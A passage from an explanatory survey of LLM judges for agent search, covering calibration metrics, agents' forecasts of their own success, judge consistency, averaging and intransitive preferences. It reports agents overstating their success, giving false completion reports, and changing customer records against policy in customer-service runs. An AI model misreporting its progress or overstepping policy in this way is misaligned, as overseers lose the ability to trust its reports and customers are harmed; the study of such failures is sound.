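| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.5% | 9.7% | 76.5% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 29.0% | 79.5% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 99.0% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 93.5% |

Llama's catch rate rose with block length, but at eight actions it also rejected 29 of the 31 correct blocks, and the two stronger judges rejected everything. Subtracting the false-rejection rate from the catch rate measures how well a judge separates correct blocks from incorrect ones, since a judge that rejects everything scores zero. Opus's score fell from 0.95 at one action to 0 at eight. Llama scored highest at two, where the extra action gave it useful context.

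The shop tasks had only 31 correct blocks, so small differences between rates mean little there. The second set of tasks, programs that use several apps, had 200 correct blocks and showed the same trend. As blocks grew from one action to eight, Opus's false rejection rate rose from 31.0% to 69.5%, while its catch rate barely changed (96.8% and 98.4%). In both settings, all six judges were best at telling good blocks from bad ones when the blocks had one or two actions.

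The test favored long blocks in one way, because the error always came last. When Han and colleagues put it fourth in a block of eight, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 caught it only 23.7% of the time, compared with 100% when it came last. The test also put long blocks at a disadvantage, because the correct ones came from reference plans. When Llama judged correct plans that an agent had drafted, its false-rejection rate at eight actions was only about a third as high, though it still rose with length.

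Most of the harm in the shop tasks came from the missing results. When Llama saw what the earlier actions in an eight-action block had returned, its false rejections fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. A judge may have good reason not to approve an exchange if it hasn't seen the order that the agent was supposed to look up first. For the tasks with several apps, the missing results explained a smaller part of the rise in false rejections. Giving the judge predicted results instead of real ones barely helped at eight actions.

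This is a reason to approve the next one or two actions, let the agent carry them out, and then judge the following ones using the results. The method by Zhu and colleagues in the previous section is similar, since it checks the outcome of each planned action separately.

### Rejecting a whole plan

Judging a written plan raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a pilot study from September 2026 in which an agent answered questions that each required four linked facts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a plan for each question, then judged whether the plan would lead to an answer. It rejected all five plans. It repeatedly objected that a plan didn't guarantee that two things were the same, such as the person found in one search and the person needed for the next. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan couldn't resolve this objection.

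The rejections may still have been right, even though the judge's stated reason was poor, because the system did better when it fell back to answering without a plan. In the study as a whole, only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that used the same checks without a plan. The plans split a small number of allowed steps among their parts, and one wrong answer early on misled every later search.

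Five plans are too few to tell how strict this judge is, let alone how strict plan judges are in general. A judge that rejects 55% of plans would reject five in a row about 5% of the time, so this one could be anything from moderately strict to certain to reject every plan. The pilot also had no set of plans known to be good, so it couldn't measure false rejections. And because the same small model wrote and judged the plans, we can't tell whether a stronger judge would have raised better objections.

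## Can a score be read as a probability of success?

People can check a yes-or-no verdict against a single case. A score of 0.8 is harder to check because an agent with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five. It takes many cases with that score to see whether about 80% of them succeed.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if agents go on to succeed from 80% of the states it scores 0.8, from 30% of those it scores 0.3, and so on.

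| Judge's score | States | Runs that succeeded | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of states in each row. Here it is (100 × 0.30 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 0.18. Real judges give many different scores, so researchers first group the scores into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and the ECE depends somewhat on the bins they choose.

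The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For a score of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower values are better for both measures.

A third measure, AUROC, covers ranking alone. It is the probability that a state from which the agent succeeded has a higher score than one from which it failed, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. These are the results for the judge above and two alternatives:

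| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, as above | 0.18 | 0.254 | 0.68 |
| 0.36 for every state | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 instead | 0 | 0.206 | 0.68 |

The overall success rate is 72 out of 200, or 0.36. A judge that gives this number to every state is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling states apart, as Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). It gets a better Brier score than the original judge, whose scores are too high. Correcting the original scores gives the best Brier score of the three. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, because it leaves the states in the same order.

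### When the numbers matter

A program that chooses the best of several sibling states uses only the order of their scores, so it would make the same choice with the original scores as with the corrected ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) make this point about best-of-N selection and beam search in *Know What You Don't Know*. UCT also depends on the size of the scores, because it adds them to an exploration term. A judge that spreads its scores too widely has the same effect as an exploration constant that is set too low.

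A rule with a fixed threshold depends on the actual values of the scores. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so accepting made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%. Each model could solve about half of the tasks it was offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

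Budgets also depend on the numbers. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 99% chance of at least one success, a program needs three attempts if p is 0.8 and seven if p is 0.5. If the judge says 0.8 when the truth is 0.5, the program stops after three attempts and has only an 87.5% chance.

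Multiplying step scores can give the wrong probability that all the steps succeed, even when each score is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A score of 0.5 is right for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the true chance is zero.

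In real runs, good steps tend to occur together. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. The agent had a 62% chance of getting through 20 steps without an incorrect one, but multiplying the success rates of the 20 steps gives 49%. For 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

### Why an unfinished run is hard to score

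To give a probability of success, a judge often has to estimate how good the agent is, how many steps remain and how hard the task is. It also needs the overall success rate. Suppose a filtered list of kettles appears twice as often in runs that succeed as in runs that fail. A run that shows this same page has a 67% chance of success if half of all runs succeed, but an 18% chance if only 10% do.

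Park and colleagues measured the resulting errors in mathematics. They used a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to score partial solutions by six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To estimate the true chance of success, they had the model that wrote each partial solution continue it many times. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.28 on the 500 problems in MATH500, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Most errors were overestimates, and these were largest for weak solvers and hard problems. The process reward model has no information about which solver will continue the solution.

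Standard corrections, which adjust all scores by the same rule, worked poorly on the AIME problems because the size of the overestimate varied from case to case. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of the process reward model on solutions to 500 other problems, so that it predicts several quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, since the true chance should exceed it in nine cases out of ten. Training for this quantile penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate.

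This lowered the ECE to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to 0.10 or less on AIME. But a model can get a low ECE on AIME just by predicting failure, because the solvers got at most 14% of these problems right in a single attempt.

The researchers then used the cautious estimate to set the number of attempts per problem, up to 64. The table shows the share of MATH500 problems that each of three of the solvers got right, with the average share of the 64 attempts used in brackets.

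| Solver | One attempt | 64 attempts | Number set by original scores | Number set by corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2%) | 46.2% (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |

With the original scores, the program made about one attempt per problem. Because it aimed for a 99% chance of success, the process reward model must have given nearly every problem a score of at least 0.99 before any solution existed. With the corrected scores, the program kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts while using a quarter to two-thirds of the compute. On AIME it saved less than 10%, because it correctly treated most problems as hard. Park and colleagues did not test agents, whose attempts take more compute and may not be independent if they change the same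 account or website.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent's own forecast could solve part of this problem, since the agent might know its abilities better than an outside judge. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), using 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success at three points during the run. Another copy reviewed the finished code. The table shows the average estimates.

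| Model | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The columns all cover the same tasks, so calibrated estimates would average 35%, 22% and 27% at every point. Individual estimates should rise in runs that are going well and fall in the others. Instead, the averages for successful and failed runs fell together and stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's average estimate happened to pass through the correct value as it fell, but at 75% of the steps its estimates had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

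A standard formula fitted to the results easily corrected the level of GPT-5.2-Codex's scores for finished code, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a formula keeps the cases in the same order, so it couldn't improve the AUROC of 0.58. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE only to 0.30 and didn't improve the ranking either. The same instruction raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

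Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move the other way. They asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on those they failed. The two studies may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues told a separate copy to look for signs of confusion.

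An average over all points in a run can hide large errors. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps and forecast its success at each step. The forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, yet the overall expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.125. Part of the reason is that easy runs end early, so most runs that reach step six fail, and the forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect this. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. Its forecasts were about 25 points too high early on and 61 points too high later, although the later figure is based on only 13 forecasts.

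In the household runs, a formula that used only the number of steps so far ranked states better than the agents' own forecasts did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's forecasts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula scored 0.77 and the agent 0.29, so Llama was usually more confident in the runs that failed. Correcting Llama's forecasts reduced their ECE to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every state the same number, like the constant judge in the table above.

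A model's confidence in a step and its confidence in the whole task can also be wrong in opposite directions. Late in its runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in single steps was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. A correction fitted to one of these scores would make the other less accurate.

### Training a better forecast

Another approach infers confidence from the record of a run instead of asking the model for it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of a run from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token as it writes. These features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step and how many steps there are. A linear model turns them into a probability of success. The researchers chose a small model because labelled runs are scarce, and with 100 to 400 runs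 it was more reliable than neural networks.

A January 2026 test of the method used models that included GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the confidence that agents stated. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59, so the ranking also improved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement there came from lowering scores that were far too high. The method scored finished runs, and it works only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

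In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to forecast their own success during a run. After each action, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B stated its chance of finishing the task. The agent tried each task six times, and training rewarded it for success and for accurate forecasts. The reward for a forecast c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the agent's true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, a forecast of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while a forecast of 1 gets 0.60.

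In ALFWorld, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the reduction came from the agents learning that success was rare. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs were longer, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful runs. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so most were only slightly better than that.

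Hathidara compared successful and failed runs in four ways to find out what else the agent had learned. Each comparison is an AUROC that restricts which forecasts can be paired.

| What is compared | What can produce a high AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Easy tasks, late steps in failed runs, or foresight about the attempt |
| The average forecast for each task | Knowing which tasks are easy |
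| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Late steps in failed runs, or foresight about the attempt |
| The same step number in attempts at the same task | Foresight about the attempt |

Over whole runs, a score that simply fell with each step beat the trained agents' scores on the broadest comparison. Over the first three steps, that score was no better than chance, while training raised the agents' AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But training brought no clear improvement in comparisons between attempts at the same task. The agents had learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner, from the first step, before they had seen the result of any action.

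This kind of foresight helps an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but it is of little use in a tree search, where all the branches belong to the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text games, training did improve comparisons between attempts by 0.07 during the first three steps, but the effect disappeared over the full run. Hathidara tested only small models in text environments, so stronger agents may learn more.

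### Making successive estimates agree

An estimate can also be checked against the next one in the same run. In the earlier kettle example, the chance of success on the results page was 0.60, the weighted average of 0.70 after the price filter and 0.45 after the advertisement. True probabilities always average out this way, so if a judge's scores rise on average from one step to the next, some of them must be wrong.

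Temporal-difference calibration uses this property to train a judge. For a run with estimates f₁ to f_T and final outcome y, which is 1 or 0, training minimizes

(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + … + (f_T − y)²

In each pair, training moves the earlier estimate towards the later one. The last term ties the estimates to the actual outcome. Without it, a judge could satisfy all the other terms by always giving the same score.

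Temporal-difference training can use information from other runs to score a step, which is its advantage over training every estimate on the final outcome. Suppose only one run in the data opened a buying guide, and that run went on to the right product page but then failed. A judge trained only on final outcomes would score the guide near 0. But if 100 other runs passed through the same product page and 70 succeeded, the page is worth about 0.7. Temporal-difference training gives the guide a similar score because the guide led to that page.

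*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate with the lowest expected Brier score at each step is the value, as defined in reinforcement learning. Methods for learning values can therefore produce calibrated scores. The paper's evidence comes entirely from robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. On new tasks with a real WidowX robot arm, the paper's method reduced one predictor's Brier score from 0.34 to 0.19. In a simulation with the same robot model, OpenVLA, the score improved only from 0.206 to 0.197. In a simulation with another model, π0-FAST, one of the other predictors got worse, from 0.148 to 0.163.

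It is unclear how well this would work for a language model judging web or office tasks. The robot predictors learned from hundreds of runs by the same policy on a small set of tasks. A web agent has to handle far more varied pages, and its developer may replace the underlying model every few months, which changes the success probabilities.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also describe a stopping rule that doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities. They set aside some successful runs and use them to choose a threshold for each point in time, so that the rule stops only a small share of successful runs, such as 10%. This limit holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as new runs resemble those set aside. The limit doesn't ensure that the rule stops many failing runs.

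### Work done and chance of success

Progress and the chance of success can differ widely, as with the kettle agent that had no password. In Lin and colleagues' household runs, a planning program calculated how many actions remained before the goal. About 60% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs that contained an error later got as close to the goal as they had been before it, but only 10% of all the runs with an error succeeded. According to the researchers, the agents had used too much of their 50-step limit undoing the damage. A kettle agent five actions from the goal has made the same progress whether it has 20 steps left or four, but it can't finish in four.

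Many agent programs nevertheless use the model's own progress report to decide whether to continue. In September 2026, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu) tested such reports on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. The researchers told agents to end every message to the customer with a label for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. They worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the environment. For messages sent before the agent had acted, they accepted either of the first two labels, because the environment's state is the same in both cases.

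On the telecom tasks, four of 11 models usually left out the label. The table shows how often some of the other seven gave the correct label.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Among the five models that were least accurate partway through a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels at that point named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task complete too early. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much more accurate partway through, but often failed to report that a task was complete. Some of these errors may come from a different understanding of "completed". In some tasks, the correct ending was to transfer the customer to a person, which finishes the agent's work without solving the customer's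 problem.

The figures for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra also depend on how the program reads their replies. GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes wrapped its messages in a data format that the original program rejected, and GPT-6 Astra did so every time. GPT-6 Astra scored zero until the researchers removed the wrapper.

A second test used 12 scripted tasks with fixed conversations. Here the models more often left out the report or called a tool instead. In one experiment, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining work to another system. The task was still unfinished, but the share of false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agents may have meant that they had nothing left to do rather than that the task was done.

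Wang and colleagues also had eight models carry out the scripted tasks under two stopping rules. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower when a program used the stage labels to decide when to stop than when it stopped once the agent made no further tool calls. The program using labels ended 22.7% of its runs because a label was missing and 1.6% because the agent reported completion too soon. The agents' instructions also differed between the two set-ups, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

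## Does a judge repeat its own verdict, and does averaging help?

A search often chooses between pages whose scores differ by a few hundredths, so a small change in one score can change which branch it follows. Suppose the judge scores the kettle page filtered by price at 0.70 and the one sorted by price at 0.65. The search continues from the filtered page, but four kinds of inconsistency could reverse that choice.

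| What changes | Filter | Sorting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the call | 0.62 | 0.66 | The same model wrote a different rationale |
| The judge model | 0.50 | 0.58 | Another model gave less credit for a shorter list |
| The presentation | 0.64 | 0.69 | The program put the sorted page first in the prompt |
| The serving software | 0.66 | 0.67 | The provider updated the software that runs the model |

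Not every inconsistency affects a search. If a stricter judge lowers both pages' scores by 0.2, the filtered page still ranks first, though both may now fall below the threshold at which the search gives up.

### How much each change matters

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

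A judge's verdicts can vary somewhat even at temperature 0. The order in which a server adds up numbers can depend on how busy it is, and the resulting rounding differences can change a close choice between two words. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (September 2026), a study of single answers, found that a judge's verdicts varied between runs at temperature 0 with the model version fixed. Changing the judge mattered more than rerunning it. Of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 held with every judge.

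Repeated calls on one day can't reveal a change in the serving software. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so their results describe only March and April 2026. An update during a long search can leave scores from before and after it in the same tree. A developer can check for such changes by periodically rescoring a stored set of pages. A later section covers a test of software versions on agent trajectories.

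Norman and colleagues had 21 judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it preferred the same position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position preference. Answer length had very little effect on any of the judges, though the study used only one prompt format.

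*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges by damaging a good answer, so the original is known in advance to be better. The paper also defines nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory, including dropping a step, inserting a call to an invented tool and padding the run with repeated steps. The padded run is longer but worse, so a judge that prefers it is probably rewarding length.

The paper reports results only for text answers, judged in June 2026 by a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. In English, the judge chose the better answer 81.5% of the time, but it picked the same answer in both orders for only 63% of pairs. If the judge never declared a tie, these figures imply that all of its consistent choices were right. In Swahili, it was consistent for 48% of pairs, and about 83% of those choices were right. Asking in both orders can therefore show which verdicts to doubt, although the damage in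 these tests was probably easier to spot than the difference between two reasonable clicks.

### What averaging removes

A common remedy is to ask several times and average the scores, as Plan-MCTS does for its macro-score. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in one score, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two scores for the same page. The variance of the average of N scores is

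σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The first term comes from mistakes the scores share. If the judge reads a greyed-out checkbox as an active filter, it will probably do so again on the next call, and the average will also be too high. The table shows the standard deviation of the average when σ is 0.2.

| Scores averaged | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
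|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.141 |

When the errors in repeated scores of the same page have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them is no more accurate than averaging two scores with independent errors. Suppose one page is really worth 0.1 more than another, and the errors are normally distributed and independent between the two pages. With one score for each page, the program picks the better page 64% of the time. Averaging five scores per page raises this to 68%, and averaging more can't raise it above 69%. If the errors in repeated scores were also independent, averaging five would give 79%.

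The formula describes how errors spread around their average. If that average isn't zero, the judge has a bias, and averaging its scores doesn't remove it. A bias that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice between two pages, but a bias towards one kind of page does. Suppose sorting is really worth 0.65 and the filter 0.60, but the judge overrates filtered pages by 0.10. With one score per page, the program correctly chooses sorting 43% of the time. With 20 independent scores per page, that falls to 21%, because the random errors that sometimes offset the bias have mostly cancelled out.

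How much averaging helps depends on where the variation comes from. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores for single answers to differences between calls on the same question. Averaging five calls would cut that share to about 14%. It would not reduce the rest of the variance, which includes real differences in quality and any mistakes that the judge repeats every time.

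A program can also vary the wording of the prompt between calls. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging then reduces variation from wording as well as from repetition, provided that all the wordings mean the same thing. It doesn't reduce the effect of the model, the temperature or the scoring method unless the researcher varies those too. Five calls with five wordings may therefore be more useful than five identical calls. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents, similarly varies the order by comparing each pair of trajectories twice, with their positions swapped.

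### Panels of different judges

Using several models should lower the correlation between scores, because different models may make different mistakes. N scores with correlation ρ are worth as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so averaging helps more when ρ is lower.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open-weight models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

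Both studies used single items or answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower for agent steps. Judges that all see the same out-of-date page will probably make the same mistake.

### Two verdicts on the same agent run

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on professional tasks and checks each run against a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 twice judged Claude Opus 4.8's runs on 50 tasks. The two sets of verdicts differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions (Cohen's kappa 0.907). Each set differed from human verdicts about as often (3.6% and 3.4%), so this judge was both consistent and accurate.

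Yet small differences in individual decisions led to larger differences in the results for whole tasks, as with the checklists in *OpenComputer*. In the first set, Opus met every requirement about how to carry out the work in 13 of 50 tasks (26%), compared with 10 (20%) in the second.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 also judged the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each agent met every requirement, for both the finished work and the process. The agents had written instructions for the type of task.

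| Judge and requirements | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, finished work | 52 | 42 | 20 |
| Sonnet 5.5, finished work | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, process | 26 | 24 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5, process | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Sonnet was much stricter but ranked the agents in the same order, both here and on the study's four other measures. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because Opus leads GLM by a single task in three of the four rows. GPT-5.5's second set of process verdicts for Opus gave it 20%, which would have put it behind GLM.

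Repeatability also depends on what the judge is asked to score. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, to measure agreement between repeated judgements of agents' web research. Alpha was 0.93 for the agent's efficiency and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower for the quality of its plan and the consistency of its reasoning.

### Why agreement on averages says little about a branch

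Oh, Do and colleagues (*Foundations of Proactive Agents*, September 2026) used Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge 2,070 runs in which an assistant handled tasks over several simulated days. The runs came from 23 configurations, each combining a model with the software around it.

The two judges used the scale differently. On whether the work was correct and based on what the agent had seen, Gemini's scores averaged 0.60 and Qwen's averaged 0.43. The mean difference and the mean absolute difference were both 0.17, so Gemini must have scored almost every run at least as high as Qwen did.

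The judges also marked whether the agent had put an urgent task first and explicitly postponed a competing one. They agreed on 89.7% of runs, but mostly because both usually marked this behavior absent, and kappa was only 0.44. Of the runs where at least one judge marked it present, both did so in only about a third. Yet when Oh and colleagues averaged each judge's decisions for each configuration, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.95. The judges ranked the 23 configurations almost identically on overall task performance.

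One reason for the difference is that each configuration's average covers 90 runs. If the errors in those runs are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 9.5 times smaller than that of a single run. A search may have only one score for a branch, and averaging it with other branches' scores would hide the differences between branches that the search depends on.

The configurations also differed far more than two neighbouring branches usually do, with overall task scores from 14 to 67 out of 100. Suppose two judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their scores have a correlation of 0.9 if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.2 if that standard deviation is 0.05, as it might be among pages one click apart.

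*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect by simulation. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, a standard measure of reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A reliability figure from one set of cases therefore may not apply to another. To find out whether two judges would choose the same branch, a developer has to test them on sets of sibling branches.

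### Preferences that go in circles

Comparing branches directly avoids some of the drift in separate scores, but the comparisons may be inconsistent. Suppose the judge prefers the filter to sorting, sorting to a buying guide, and the buying guide to the filter. These intransitive preferences form a cycle with no best option. In a knockout tournament, whichever option skips the first round wins. If the filter meets sorting first, it wins that round but then loses to the buying guide.

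The measured rates of intransitivity come from single answers, not agent steps. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of three answers to the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were intransitive in 4% to 8% of cases, depending on which models wrote the answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 21% to 23%. GPT-4 Turbo's were intransitive most often when the three models were similarly good, as sibling branches often are. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

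Even if a judge rarely produces cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), a comparison of several branches can easily contain one. Five branches contain ten possible sets of three, so if each set has an independent 4% chance of forming a cycle, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because cycles tend to cluster. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models on comparisons of texts. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three formed cycles, but between a third and half of the source documents had at least one, and on the worst document nearly a third of the sets were cycles.

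As with agreement between judges, averaging can hide these inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they ranked models by averaging GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all instructions. That helps with ranking models, but a search has to choose among the options on one page.

Repeating the comparisons removes only the cycles that arise by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejected random noise around a single ranking as the explanation for such inconsistencies in every model and dataset it examined. A judge might use different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might favor the option that shortens the search more when it compares the filter with sorting, but the one that teaches the agent more when it compares the filter with the buying guide.

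A judge that scores all the options in one call, as in Agent Alpha, can't produce a cycle because numbers always have an order. But the order may change on the next call, and it may conflict with direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats such conflicts as a separate kind of inconsistency.

Judges find larger sets of options harder even without cycles. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents picked out the sound run less often when it was grouped with four to seven flawed runs than when it was paired with one. Accuracy fell most when the flaws were in the process. Some drop is unavoidable, because each extra flawed run gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

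### Consistent but wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini judged 2,160 finished customer-service conversations from the airline and retail tasks in τ²-Bench. It judged each conversation twice, without seeing the company's policy. Its two verdicts matched in 98.2% of cases, but its final verdict matched the benchmark's own check in only 56.2%.

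The judge passed 2,065 of the conversations (96%), including 929 of the 1,007 that failed the benchmark's check. A judge that passed everything would have matched the check in 53.4% of cases, only about three points less often than this judge did. The high consistency is also less impressive because two judges that each passed 95% of conversations at random would agree about 90% of the time.

The benchmark's check can be wrong too, so two people labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in a sample of 120 conversations. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels matched the benchmark's check in 82% of cases and the judge's verdict in 58%. In 40% of cases the judge passed work that the people rejected, and in 2% it rejected work they accepted. Calling the same judge again could have corrected few of these mistakes, since two calls rarely gave different answers.

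Giving the judge the policy document didn't help much either. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed a customer's record when it shouldn't have, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 with and without the policy. GPT-5.6-Sol passed six without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

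## Why can steps that look right fail to bring the goal nearer?

A judge that scores single steps accurately and consistently can still approve every step of a run that makes no progress toward the goal. The table uses examples involving a kettle to show good and bad micro-judgements combined with rising and falling macro-judgements, and gives the chance of success before and after each action.

| Action | Did it work? | Chance of success |
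|---|---|---|
| Apply the price filter | Yes | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Open and close the filter panel for the third time | Yes | 0.60 → 0.59 |
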